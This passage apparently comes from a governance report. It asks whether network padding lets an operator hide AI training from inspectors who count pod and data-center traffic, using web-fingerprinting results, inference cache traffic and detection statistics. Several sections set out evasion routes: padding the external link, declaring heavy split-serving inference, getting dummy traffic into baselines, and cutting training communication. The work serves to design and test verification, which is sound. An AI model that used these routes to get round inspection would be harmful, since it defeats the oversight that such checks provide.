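Miller and colleagues' own attack withstood the padding better, with its accuracy falling from 89% to 59%. It recognized clusters of similar bursts and used the links between pages to predict what a user would visit next. They therefore designed another defence, called Burst, that pads whole bursts instead of packets. For each website, it sorts the burst sizes and adds them to a group, starting with the smallest, until padding them all to the largest would add more traffic than a set limit. It then starts a new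 group. This applies the lower bound's grouping by size to parts of a visit. Burst reduced the attack's accuracy from 89% to 27% with only 9% more traffic, but this good result depends on the pages being similar to begin with.

### Reviews of cheap defences

Designers of later defences mostly tried to avoid the overhead of constant-rate sending by adding random dummy packets. In *SoK*, Mathews, Holland and colleagues (2023) re-tested nine of these defences using neural networks trained on defended traffic. They used visits to 95 websites over Tor, and the best attack identified the site correctly 95% of the time when the traffic was undefended. The table shows some of their results. Its figures for BuFLO and Tamaraw come from earlier tests on different recordings, so comparisons with those two are approximate.

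| Defence | What it does | Extra bytes | Extra time | Best attack's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFD | Lengthens each burst by a random percentage | 54% | 0% | 94% |
| Front | Adds random dummy packets, mostly near the start | 48% | 0% | 82% |
| Interspace | Adds dummy packets by randomized rules | 98% | 0% | 76% |
| DynaFlow | Sends at a steady rate that it adjusts during the visit | 141% | 6% | 38% |
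| Tamaraw | Sends at fixed rates and pads to multiples of *L* | 328% | 242% | 17% |
| BuFLO | Sends at a fixed rate for a minimum time | 246% | 137% | 14% |
| TrafficSliver | Splits the traffic over five routes | 0% | 0% | 5% |

DFD's designers reported less than 15% accuracy for every attack they tried, but they had trained the attacker on bursts padded by a fixed percentage and tested it on bursts padded by varying percentages. When Mathews and colleagues trained and tested the attacker on varying percentages, the defence had almost no effect, because padding left long bursts long and short bursts short.

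DynaFlow reveals only its rate and length, which are both coarse features. Mathews and colleagues first attacked it using hand-designed features and were right 18% of the time. They then divided each visit into slices of 25 packets and gave a neural network the average gap between packets in each slice, and accuracy rose to 38%. Adjusting the rate to the page saves bytes but also reveals something about the page.

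The totals in the table don't show how unevenly the defences spread their padding. Front increased total traffic across all visits by 48%, but increased each visit's traffic by 339% on average. Large pages received little padding for their size, although they are the most distinctive and the hardest to protect.

TrafficSliver did best and added no bytes, because it hides traffic by splitting it across several routes. This works only if the observer sees just one of the routes. An inspector with a counter on every pod uplink sees all of them and can put the traffic back together.

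*A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (2025) also reports that lightweight defences often fail against the newest attacks. *Lightening the Load* (2025) describes how later attacks overcame the low-overhead defences Front and Surakav. It attributes part of the overhead of designs like Tamaraw to fixed schedules that ignore the differences between pages, and proposes a provable defence with lower overhead, based on clustering.

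*Local Order Matters* (2026), which presents a new attack on Front, points to evidence that attacks lose accuracy when users have several tabs open.

### Padding a chatbot's replies

Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft already pad streamed chatbot replies, adding random text of varying length to each part to hide the lengths of the words. McDonald and Bar Or tested this on GPT-4o mini as Microsoft served it. They scored their classifier on both finding the target conversations and avoiding false alarms, with 100% being perfect. Padding lowered the score only from 97.5% to 92.9%.

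The researchers thought the remaining signal probably came from timing and accumulated sizes, which padding each piece leaves largely intact. Their other tests suggest that timing was only part of it. The same kind of classifier scored 77% using timing alone on an unpadded version of this service. That test used different recordings, so the comparison is rough, but the gap between 77% and 92.9% is large enough to suggest that sizes were still useful after padding.

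Their test of dummy packets separated sizes from timing more directly. They simulated adding dummies of realistic sizes at random intervals, which made the traffic two to three times as large, and then scored classifiers that used only sizes or only timing. The results for five of the eight models show the range.

| Model | Sizes only, before and after | Timing only, before and after |
|---|---|---|
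| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.2% → 93.8% | 79.6% → 75.9% |
| Mistral Large | 95.3% → 88.6% | 64.4% → 64.6% |
| Grok 3 mini (xAI) | 90.0% → 72.1% | 70.4% → 66.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 (Microsoft) | 87.8% → 70.8% | 63.7% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 81.0% → 81.7% | 82.2% → 81.7% |

In these examples, doubling or tripling the traffic lowered the size-only classifier's score by up to 18 points and the timing-only classifier's by less than 4. The dummy traffic made almost no difference to either classifier on Gemini, which already sent about 55 tokens at a time.

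Sending tokens in groups adds no bytes and makes users wait slightly longer for each piece. In simulations, groups of five removed most of the risk for most models, though GPT-4o mini's score fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%. McDonald and Bar Or judged that random padding, too, probably left no practical risk from current attacks. But none of the methods they tested hid how much the model wrote. They describe how Zhang and colleagues had earlier estimated the number of tokens in a reply from the total response time and used it to infer, for example, the language of a translation.

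### What an extra byte buys

Padding helps hide a total only if it brings the total to a value that another activity might also produce. *Optimally Hiding Object Sizes with Constrained Padding* (Reed and Reiter, 2021) states this as a limit. If a sender pads each file to at most *c* times its original size, a file more than *c* times larger or smaller than every other file will always be identifiable, whatever padding method the sender uses.

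They illustrate their methods with ten photographs of between 2.5 and 34 megabytes. Two of them, at 13.3 and 13.6 megabytes, differ by only 2%, so a sender can make them match with very little padding. The three smallest are 2.5, 3.8 and 7.9 megabytes. If the sender adds at most 50% to each photograph, none of these three can reach the size of the next one up, so an observer can identify them even when they are padded.

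If two activities move *v* and *V* bytes, where *V* is larger, making their totals match requires padding the smaller one with at least *V*/*v* − 1 times its own traffic. That is 100% extra if the larger activity moves twice as many bytes, and 9,900% if it moves a hundred times as many. In a cluster, the smaller activity is normally inference, so honest operators with nothing to hide would have to send the padding.

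## How much more traffic does training move than inference, and where?

Padding cannot disguise a hidden training run whose real traffic, *R*, exceeds the most that an inspector would accept as inference, *A*. For a pod that exchanges only prompts and answers with the outside, estimates put *R* about 100,000 times above *A*. But large AI services also send other data between machines, and in some designs *R* is only a small multiple of *A* or even falls below it. The size of the gap depends on which machines the inspector's boundary encloses.

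### Training and inference on two servers

In July 2026 Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured training and inference traffic on the same small cluster, which had two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs each. An Ethernet link that can carry 12.5 GB/s each way connected the servers. A program on each server reported byte counts every 15 seconds, and the researchers averaged these over five minutes.

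For training, Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, ran for 400 steps on web text. Each GPU stored only a share of the weights, a layout called full sharding, so the GPUs had to collect the missing weights from one another whenever the model made predictions, and then exchange gradients. For inference, the larger Llama 2 70B answered questions on just one server, so the link carried little besides requests and answers.

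Training traffic between the servers averaged about 1 GB/s, about 100,000 times the roughly 10 kB/s for text inference. In a separate comparison, fully sharded runs of Llama 3.1 8B and of a second model with a different structure reached 2 to 3 GB/s, and one of these runs moved more than 10 TB in total. The graphs show this traffic as a flat line because 15-second samples blur together the short bursts in which the GPUs exchanged data at close to the link's full speed.

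Image and video inference moved more data than text inference. Generating one 1024×1024 image every two seconds produced peaks of about 700 kB/s. That is less than a thousandth of 1 GB/s, although Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe it as roughly an order of magnitude below training. Five-second video clips needed more computation per file, so transfers were further apart and traffic was lower than for images.

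The inference load was light, at one request every two seconds with answers of about 500 words. A server handling a hundred times as many requests would send about 1 MB/s, which would cut the ratio to between 1,000 and 3,000. The training models were also small enough to fit on one or two GPUs, unlike large production models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that they left out common serving techniques such as caching, which affect the ratio more than the number of requests does.

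### Estimates for a large model

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also estimated the gap for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At 2 bytes per weight, its gradient is 1.342 TB. If each training step takes 10 seconds, a group of GPUs holding one copy of the model must send

1.342 TB ÷ 10 s = 134 GB/s

and receive the same amount, for a total of about 270 GB/s. They round this to an order of 10¹¹ bytes per second. For inference they took a rack of 72 GPUs, each producing 10,000 tokens per second:

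72 × 10,000 tokens/s × 2 bytes = 1.44 MB/s.

In one direction, then, training moves about 93,000 times as much as inference.

The step time is the least certain of these numbers because it depends on how much text each copy processes between synchronizations. A step of 100 seconds would reduce the ratio to about 9,300. The assumed inference speed is on the high side, so the estimated gap is conservative. CoreWeave, a cloud provider, ran DeepSeek-R1 on 68 GPUs of one rack and reported 441,740 output tokens per second, or about 6,500 per GPU.

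However, this calculation counts only the model's output, and prompts are often much longer than answers. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* estimates the traffic in both directions for a 72-GPU rack serving a model with 6 trillion weights. If the rack used half its peak computing power to read prompts, it could read about 450,000 tokens per second. At 4 bytes of text per token, that is 1.8 MB/s of incoming data, or 5 to 6 MB/s with encryption and formatting. Outgoing text would add 1 to 2 MB/s. Images need 50 to 150 bytes per token, so a rack reading mostly images could receive 30 to 60 MB/s.

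Lucid Computing is developing a product that limits pod traffic, so it has a commercial interest in a large gap between training and inference traffic. It also says an AI research tool produced the appendix containing these estimates. But the arithmetic is easy to check, and the text figures are close to those of Sarbakysh and Moskvin. Even 60 MB/s is about 1/2,200 of the 134 GB/s estimated for training a much smaller model.

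### Serving systems that split the work

These estimates assume that a whole copy of the model, with everything it needs to answer a request, sits inside the boundary. Many large services instead run the two phases of answering a request, prefill and decode, on separate machines because the phases need different things from the hardware. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of computation. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, which depends more on how fast the chips can read their memory.

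The decode machine needs the results of prefill. For every token it has read, the model stores a set of numbers, called the KV cache, that it uses when writing later tokens. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of this cache as 70 KB per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B. At 2 bytes per token of text, that is about 35,000 times the size of the text for DeepSeek-V3 and 258,000 times for Llama.

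*Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that serves the chatbot Kimi. As a prefill machine finishes each layer of the model, it streams that layer's cache to the chosen decode machine. In an hour of sampled requests, the average prompt was 8,590 tokens long and the average answer 182. A prompt of that length takes up about 17 kB as tokens, but its cache would take up about 600 MB with DeepSeek-V3 and 4.4 GB with Llama 3.1 405B.

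How fast a machine produces cache depends on the model's design. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measured the rate on servers with eight H200 GPUs processing 32,000-token prompts. MiniMax-M2.5, a conventional model, produced about 7.5 GB/s. Ring-2.5-1T, which has more than four times as many weights, produced only 0.3 GB/s. Most of its layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of a record of every token, and the remaining layers compress their records.

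Coding agents increase the traffic further. An agent works in many short turns, each adding something like a test result to a long history. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (Yoon and Yu, 2026) used records of 4,300 coding sessions, in which a typical turn added 1,100 tokens to a context of about 67,000. The prefill machines keep the cache from earlier turns, so they process only the new tokens. But if a different decode machine writes the next answer, it needs the cache for the entire history, about 20 GB for Llama 3.1 70B. The prefill machines finish their computation in less than a fifth of a second. From measured prefill times, Yoon and Yu calculated that these machines would have to send a median of 28.6 GB/s per GPU to keep up.

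In one production application at Alibaba, Yoon and Yu found that transferring the cache typically took 1.1 times as long as prefill. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (DeepSeek AI Insights, 2025), an unofficial repost of DeepSeek's own account, reports that the company's service received 608 billion input tokens in 24 hours and ran on an average of about 227 eight-GPU servers. Yoon and Yu say that DeepSeek sends the full cache to a decode machine on every turn. At 70 KB per token, that is a rough average of 43 petabytes a day, or 2.2 GB/s per server.

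The table converts these rates to 72 GPUs and compares them with training a model of the same size. The training column uses the 10-second step from Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate for every model. Smaller models might take shorter steps, which would raise their training traffic.

| What leaves the 72 GPUs during inference | Model | Inference | Training | Training ÷ inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
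| Answers only | DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion weights) | 0.0014 GB/s | 134 GB/s | 93,000 |
| Cache, prefill machines only | Ring-2.5-1T (1 trillion) | 2.9 GB/s | 200 GB/s | 70 |
| Cache, daily average over all machines | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 (671 billion) | 20 GB/s | 134 GB/s | 7 |
| Cache, prefill machines only | MiniMax-M2.5 (229 billion) | 67 GB/s | 46 GB/s | 0.7 |
| Cache, agent turns that change machines | Llama 3.1 70B (70 billion) | 2,060 GB/s | 14 GB/s | 0.007 |

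In the last two rows, honest inference sends more traffic than training. The last row is an extreme case, because it describes the prefill machines only while they work on turns that move to a new decode machine. Even so, an inspector who set *A* high enough to allow such a service would leave plenty of room for a training run.

Operators can avoid some of this cache traffic. Yoon and Yu estimate that if the operator keeps each session on the same decode machine, only 7.6% of agent turns still need to move their cache. The architecture of models like Ring-2.5-1T also reduces the traffic. The cache moves only from prefill machines to decode machines, whereas gradients move in both directions.

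### Caches on shared storage

Operators also save caches to avoid processing the same text twice. DeepSeek found 342 billion of its 608 billion daily input tokens, or 56%, in a cache on disk. Loading that much cache requires about 280 GB/s across the service, or 1.2 GB/s per server on average. DeepSeek's *open infra index*, the company's guide to its published software, reports peaks of more than 40 GiB/s per server for looking up caches in its file system. *DualPath* (2026) found that loading caches from storage was the main limit on performance in long agent sessions.

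If the storage sits outside the pod, all of this crosses the uplink. An inspector could require each pod to keep its own cache, but then a user's next request would have to return to the same pod, or the new pod would have to process the whole history again. Without caching, DeepSeek's machines would have had to process 608 billion input tokens a day instead of 266 billion, about 2.3 times as many. An honest operator would therefore have to use some extra computing power to give the inspector a clear signal.

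### Models that one server cannot hold

Much more data moves when a single copy of a model is spread over several servers, as is common for mixture-of-experts models. These models replace part of most layers with many small subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in each such layer and sends each token to eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. The experts are on different GPUs, so the numbers representing a token must travel to them and back in each of these layers.

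Zhao and colleagues give a formula for the amount of data. Each token is represented by about 7,000 numbers, which go to nine experts at 1 byte per number and return at 2 bytes:

7,000 × 9 × (1 + 2) bytes = 189 kB per token per layer.

Across the 58 layers that use experts, that is about 11 MB for each 2-byte token produced. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's decode servers each produced 14,800 tokens per second. DeepSeek spreads the experts over 18 servers, so almost all of the traffic leaves the server, and each server would send roughly 150 GB/s. That is more than the 134 GB/s estimated for the gradients of a whole 72-GPU group in training. LMSYS reproduced the system on 96 GPUs and reached 22,300 tokens per second per server with shorter prompts, for which the formula implies correspondingly more traffic.

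Training also sends tokens to experts, so both training and inference produce heavy traffic at the edge of a server. *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) points out that serving can send a larger share of its traffic between servers than training does. This is because operators spread the experts more widely and process smaller batches to answer users quickly. In one 96-GPU service the paper cites, communication took up to 59% of the running time.

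Traffic within a copy of the model can far exceed the gradient traffic between copies, even for other kinds of model. *Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic* (Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate for the first training step of a small GPT model on 32 GPU nodes. Splitting individual layers between GPUs generated about 85 GB of traffic, while exchanging gradients between copies generated 0.74 GB.

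Newer hardware makes it easier to draw the boundary around a whole copy of the model. Choi and colleagues give typical link speeds of 450 GB/s per GPU inside a server and 50 GB/s between servers. In a 72-GPU rack like the one in Lucid Computing's estimate, each GPU connects to the others at 900 GB/s. The rack's 13.5 TB of fast memory can hold the weights of a 6-trillion-weight model with room left for caches. If prefill, decode, the experts and the stored caches all stay inside the rack, its uplink traffic falls back to the few megabytes per second estimated for text.

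### Loading a model

Even a rack that serves a model by itself has to receive the model's weights. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment, loading the model was the only part of inference that exceeded 1 MB/s. Loading DeepSeek-R1 once moves 1.342 TB, about as much as a rack would send in 11 days of answering at 1.44 MB/s.

An inspector who ignored model loading would considerably underestimate honest traffic, because loading the model once a day adds an average of 15.5 MB/s, ten times as much as the answers. But a training run would receive as much data every 10 seconds as one model load, so its traffic would still be far higher unless the operator reloaded the model often. Some services move parts of a model more frequently. LMSYS describes rearranging experts from time to time as demand for them changes, which can involve copying weights between GPUs or loading them from disk.

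### The external link

Inference can move more traffic than training over a data center's external link. A training run within one data center needs little from outside except its data, which the operator can bring in before the run starts.

DeepSeek's service moved more text per second than training DeepSeek-V3 did, according to the company's own figures. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 30 TB at 2 bytes each, using 2,048 GPUs for about two months. If that data arrived steadily during the run, it would average about 6 MB/s. The service, on about 1,800 GPUs, handled 776 billion input and output tokens in a day, or 1.55 TB, an average of 18 MB/s. At that rate, it would move as much text in 19 days as the entire training run consumed. If users' devices did not resend the cached parts of their prompts, the serving rate would fall to about 10 MB/s, still higher than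 the training rate.

The difference is probably larger for bigger models, because they take more computation to learn from each token. Lucid Computing describes a hypothetical run that trains on 40 trillion tokens over three months, using about 440 racks. The training data would arrive at about 10 MB/s for the whole cluster, while the same racks serving DeepSeek-R1 at 1.44 MB/s each would send about 630 MB/s of answers. Images and video would require many more bytes per token, both in training and in a service that handles them.

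Neither pattern holds when the work spans several data centers. *Prefill-as-a-Service* proposes sending long prompts to a separate prefill cluster and sending the resulting cache back over an ordinary network connection. For a model with a trillion weights, it calculates that 32 prefill GPUs would send about 1.6 GB/s between the sites on average, roughly 90 times the text traffic of DeepSeek's entire service. Synchronizing two copies of a model that size every 10 seconds would take 200 GB/s in each direction.

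## Can padding close a gap of this size?

Padding only adds bytes, so the counter on a pod's uplink never reads less than *R*, the number of bytes the work itself moves. Padding can therefore raise the total of a low-traffic activity to that of a high-traffic one, but it can't do the reverse. Training usually moves more bytes through the pod uplink than inference does, so an operator who pads training traffic to hide it pushes the total further from inference.

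### The one-way argument in numbers

The same rule limits defences on the web. Dyer and colleagues considered having their constant-rate defence close the connection after a fixed time, which would have hidden the size of large pages but stopped them from working. They could therefore only add dummy traffic to the small ones. Cai, Nithyanand and Johnson (2014), in *New Approaches to Website Fingerprinting Defenses*, point out that similar websites need little extra traffic to hide among one another, while dissimilar ones need more.

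In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment, training generated 1 GB/s of traffic and text inference generated 10 kB/s, which come to 86.4 TB and 0.86 GB a day. An inspector who allowed ten times the normal inference traffic would accept 8.6 GB a day, and the training run would exceed that in about nine seconds. Padding the training traffic by 50% would only raise its total further, to about 130 TB a day.

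Mixing a few training pods in with many inference pods wouldn't hide them either. At these rates, one training pod moves as much data as 100,000 inference pods, so it would stand out even if the inspector had only the total traffic for the whole cluster. The ratio may be larger for big models. For Llama 3.1 405B on pods of 128 GPUs, Scher and Thiergart calculated 131 GB/s for gradients and 85 kB/s for prompts, a ratio of 1.5 million.

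To make the totals match, the operator must either cut the training traffic about 100,000-fold, which means changing how the model trains, or pad every genuine inference pod up to the level of training, an overhead of about 10 million percent. By comparison, BuFLO, the most wasteful defence that Dyer and colleagues tested, added at most 419%. A more practical version built by Cai and colleagues used 2.3 to 2.8 times the bandwidth of an unprotected connection.

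### What it costs to keep the links full

The figure of ten million percent is a poor guide to how hard the padding would be to send. Padding slows down a web user's other traffic, but an operator sends it over private links that might otherwise sit idle. If each GPU in a 72-GPU rack has its own 400-gigabit-per-second connection, the rack can send 3,600 GB/s. Training DeepSeek-R1 would need about 134 GB/s, less than 4% of that.

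Padding would also use little extra electricity. Röllin, Jacob and Vanbever (2025), in *It Is Time to Address Network Power Proportionality*, modelled a production cluster of about 15,000 GPUs in which the network used 12% of the power. They assumed that network equipment draws 90% as much power when idle as when busy, and the estimates they cite range from 80% to 95%. On those figures, filling idle links all day would raise the cluster's electricity use by about 1%, or 3% at most, not counting what the chips use to produce the dummy data.

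Building the network costs more than filling it with padding. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a cluster in which the network between servers takes 6 to 9% of the power budget. An operator who served text from self-contained racks could do without most of that network. But matching only the average traffic rate of training would take three 400 Gb/s links per rack, and Yoon and Yu cite prices of $583 to $1,090 for a switch port of that speed, so an operator could afford to pad every inference pod.

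The disguise would also work, because a counter would give the same reading whether the pod was training or serving. Constant-rate sending has helped protect web traffic too. According to *Lightening the Load*, the best published attack identifies 25% of visits protected by Tamaraw, compared with 67% to 97% for four lower-overhead defences that offer no formal guarantee.

However, the operator can't hide that it is padding. A rack that needs about 1.4 MB/s to send its answers would be sending 134 GB/s at all hours. The inspector couldn't tell from the total whether the padding hid a training run, but would know that the declared service doesn't need this much traffic. Unlike an eavesdropper on the web, who has to accept whatever padding the user chooses, an inspector can object to it.

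### Who sets the baseline

Whether an operator can defeat the test by filling its links therefore depends on who decides what counts as normal inference traffic. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's proposed procedure, the inspector suggests a limit, currently 1 to 10 megabits per second between servers. The operator is expected to accept it, but can negotiate a higher one by showing that its inference needs unusually heavy communication. Under a default like that, an operator who fills every link violates the limit immediately, even if it never trains anything.

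Scher and Thiergart suggest taking the baseline from the operator's own machines. The operator would run its usual permitted workloads while inspectors with temporary access to the code confirmed what was running and recorded the traffic. Later traffic would have to match this baseline, and inspectors could check the code again if it didn't. This works against padding only if the inspectors record the workloads without it. If they accept dummy traffic during the recording, it becomes part of the baseline, and training traffic could later replace it unnoticed.

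An honest operator might still want to pad its traffic, because byte counts show how busy a service is and, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge, traffic reports could reveal something about the models. An inspector could allow padding up to the limit for inference, *A*. Each pod would then send a constant few megabytes per second, which would hide the daily rise and fall in demand without allowing any more gradient traffic.

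### Declaring a heavier kind of inference

A cheating operator would be less conspicuous if it declared a service that really does move a lot of data. *Prefill-as-a-Service* describes splitting prefill and decode between machines as the standard architecture for large-scale serving, so an inspector would have no reason to find it odd. With MiniMax-M2.5 and prompts of 32,000 tokens, a group of 512 prefill GPUs would have to send about 475 GB/s. If the inspector accepted that traffic as normal, the operator might need no padding.

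The inspector could reply that much of this traffic is avoidable. The same 512 GPUs would send only about 21 GB/s when running Ring-2.5-1T, whose design keeps the cache small. Keeping each user's session on one decode machine would also remove most of the transfers. In Yoon and Yu's simulations of this arrangement, the share of requests whose answers started on time was at most 0.6 percentage points lower on cheap networks than on the best one.

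But those simulations left out the computing work of the decode machines, and balancing that work is the main reason for moving sessions around. In records from Alibaba's production service, the least busy decode machine in a group changed in 42% of consecutive five-minute periods. An operator who had to keep every session in place would probably leave some machines idle while users waited for others, so the operator could reasonably resist if an inspector asked for this.

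If the inspector accepts a split service, the direction of the traffic can help distinguish it from training. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) reports that in all the major serving systems caches travel only from prefill machines to decode machines, with no channel back, while gradients have to go both ways. An inspector who counts the two directions separately can apply the one-way argument to each. The return direction of an honest split service is nearly empty, and padding can't remove the gradients that a training run sends there.

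Scher and Thiergart go further and suggest installing equipment that lets data flow only one way between groups of chips that hold successive layers of a model. They think this would probably need custom hardware, and they are unsure how easily an operator could get around it. Counting traffic by direction is also less informative when a service stores its caches outside the pod, because its machines both write and read them.

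### Why the argument reverses at the external link

Inference usually moves more data over the external link than training does, so padding helps an operator disguise training as inference. To make the 6 MB/s of training data for DeepSeek-V3 look like the 18 MB/s of DeepSeek's service, the operator would have to add 12 MB/s, or about 1 TB a day. That is roughly 100 megabits per second, which an ordinary home fiber connection can carry.

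The 200% overhead is well within the range that researchers have tested on web pages. If the operator had brought in the training data beforehand, all 18 MB/s would have to be cover traffic, which would still be cheap. Even the hypothetical cluster of 440 racks, whose answers would add up to about 630 MB/s, would need only 5 gigabits per second.

A large total on the external link proves very little, since dummy users can produce it as easily as real ones. A small total is informative only if the operator claims to run a busy service. To learn more, the inspector has to check the contents of the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would record the time and a hash (a short code that changes if the data changes) of everything entering or leaving the data center. The inspector could later ask the operator to show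 that its declared work matches the recorded hashes.

Random dummy bytes would fail a check that answers match a declared model. Padding with answers that do match would take as much computing power as serving real users, which would leave fewer chips for training. The inspector would still have to check whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' time. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting, which means adding up the work that inspectors have verified and comparing it with what the chips could have done.

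Inference may also create heavy traffic on a data center's external link. *Prefill-as-a-Service* estimates that a 10,000-GPU data center sending caches to other sites would need about 225 GB/s of outgoing capacity, even with a model designed to keep caches small. That is slightly more than a site would send to synchronize a model of a trillion weights every ten seconds. If services like this become common, high total traffic won't be enough to identify a training run spread over several data centers, although the direction of the traffic might be.

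### What carries over from web traffic

The web experiments are encouraging for an inspector. Total bytes distinguished two padded pages far more reliably than they identified one page out of 128, and an inspector has to separate only training from inference. The traffic gap between training and inference is also far wider than the size differences that web classifiers use. Cai and colleagues found that just over half of the pages in their data had a standard deviation in size of less than 11% between visits, so even modest size differences helped to tell pages apart. In the cluster experiment, a threshold of a thousand times the usual inference traffic would still be a hundred times below ordinary training traffic.

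Both advantages depend on treating inference as one activity. Honest inference on 72 GPUs can send anything from about a megabyte per second to more than 2,000 GB/s, depending on how the operator divides the work. If any pod may run any of these designs, training resembles some of them and needs little padding to pass as one, just as similar websites need little padding to look alike. The comparison with two web pages holds only after the inspector has settled which design each pod may run.

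The web results are much less reassuring about methods other than padding. Dyer and colleagues suspected that the programs generating the traffic might hide totals more efficiently than padding. Web researchers had tried this by changing how browsers request pages, without much success. One such defence, HTTPOS, added 36% to the traffic, and an attack that Cai and colleagues cite still identified 76% of visits among 100 websites. But a browser has to download the page the user asked for, so the defence could do little about the page's size.

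Training doesn't require a fixed amount of traffic. Developers can reach similar results with very different amounts of communication, and one low-communication method cut the traffic in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test about a hundredfold. The operator can also accept more delay. Web users notice a few seconds, but a government training a model in secret might accept months. The web evidence supports the claim that totals remain informative after padding, but it doesn't show how far an operator can reduce *R* before adding any padding.

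### What "futile" means here

In the low-communication test, the link was almost silent between synchronizations and reached 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s during them. Padding can only add traffic, so it could fill the silences but couldn't lower the peaks. Hiding the rhythm by padding alone would mean keeping the link at 0.15 GB/s or more all the time, at least 15,000 times the level of text inference. To lower a peak, the operator has to delay real data, which makes each synchronization take longer.

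Padding can't make ordinary large-scale training pass for text inference on the uplink of a self-contained pod if the inspector has set the limit without padding. It can work on the external link, on any uplink where the inspector has accepted heavy traffic as normal, or once the operator has redesigned the training so that *R* is below *A*. For example, a run that moved 0.3 GB a day could reach the 0.86 GB of the inference test with about 0.56 GB of dummy traffic, and the inspector could no longer tell the two apart by their daily totals.

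## How would an inspector turn volume and duration into a test?

Because a cluster's links always carry some traffic, an inspector's test based on byte counts needs a time window over which to add up the bytes and a limit for each window. Duration is then the number of consecutive windows that exceed the limit.

The same counter readings work for any window length, so the inspector can use a short window for early warning of a heavy transfer and a long one to look for a small excess that persists.

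### What duration and bursts add to a total

Duration alone is weak evidence of training, because a chatbot service and a large training run can both last for months. It becomes useful when the inspector combines it with volume. Loading a model causes heavy traffic once, while ordinary training causes it every few seconds for weeks.

The regular timing of traffic bursts can add evidence of training. Copies of a model usually synchronize after a fixed number of steps, and the steps take similar amounts of time, so the bursts come at nearly even intervals, unlike requests from users. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests this idea on electricity instead of network traffic. Chips draw more power while they compute and less while they exchange gradients, in a cycle of about one second. The paper simulates a power meter for a whole data center and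 presents a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. When set to raise false alarms on 1% of five-minute recordings without a large training run, the program flagged at least 96% of those with one.

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways to hide the rhythm of training, but only varying the amount of work in each step very widely worked well. The strongest form of this method hid 73% of the recordings, but in a small training experiment it needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. A regular rhythm can also have innocent causes, since bulk inference jobs can run in cycles and the power controller on an NVIDIA A100 chip produced its own rhythm. An inspector could keep a list of harmless rhythms, but Kimpson and colleagues point out that an operator who knew the list could train at one of them.

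Dummy traffic added between the bursts could hide the rhythm on a network link more simply, but only if total traffic stays under the limit.

### Why a longer window can find a smaller excess

Suppose the bytes that an honest pod sends in one window vary around their average with a standard deviation of *σ*, and hidden training adds *δ* bytes to every window. After *n* windows, the hidden bytes add up to *nδ*. If the honest variation in each window is independent of the others, the high and low windows partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total grows only to *σ*√*n*. Measured in standard deviations, the excess is

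*nδ* ÷ (*σ*√*n*) = (*δ*/*σ*) × √*n*.

An excess of one tenth of a standard deviation is too small to detect in a single window. After 900 one-minute windows, or 15 hours, √*n* is 30 and the accumulated excess is three standard deviations of the total.

If the noise follows a bell curve, an alarm set at three standard deviations would go off by chance in about 1 in 740 tests with no hidden training. After 900 windows it would miss half of the hidden runs, because their average total would be at the threshold. After 2,500 windows, or about 42 hours, the excess would be five standard deviations and the alarm would catch about 98% of hidden runs.

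An inspector who tested 1,000 honest pods every 15 hours would get nearly 800 false alarms a year. Checking the running total after every window would produce even more, because each check is another chance of a false alarm.

Kimpson and colleagues use a test that inspectors can check continuously. For each five-minute window, they calculate *p*, the share of honest windows that look at least as much like training as that window does, and convert it into a factor, 1/(2√*p*). A window that looks more like training than 99% of honest ones has a factor of 5, while a typical honest window has a factor below 1. The test multiplies the factors and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. If the honest windows are independent, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1 in 1,000. In 2,000 simulated honest days, the test raised three false alarms.

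The researchers tried this test on two versions of the disguise that varies the work in each step. The first version hid 55% of single windows, but within an hour the test flagged 68% of the runs that used it, and within six hours it flagged all of them. Against the strongest version, the test flagged 87% of 200 runs within a day. In 25 of those 200 runs, the average window added no evidence, so watching longer would not have helped.

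When the difference between training and inference is large, the length of the observation window hardly matters. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on chips' readings of their power, memory use and temperature. The classifier was right 98.15% of the time with 5-second windows and 98.21% with 30-second windows.

Accumulation matters for operators who have already cut their training traffic to almost nothing. If a rack sends 1.44 MB/s of answers and its one-minute totals have a standard deviation of 10%, the hidden excess in the example is about 14 kB/s. At that rate, sending one gradient for DeepSeek-R1 would take about three years.

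### The square-root law of covert communication

Research on covert communication (hiding the fact that a message is being sent) has found a similar limit. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) shows that in *n* uses of a noisy radio channel, a sender can transmit a number of bits proportional to √*n* while a watcher does little better than guess. If the number of bits grows faster than √*n*, then as *n* increases, either the watcher becomes almost certain to detect the transmission or the receiver cannot read the message reliably. The watcher can detect the transmission just by measuring the total power received.

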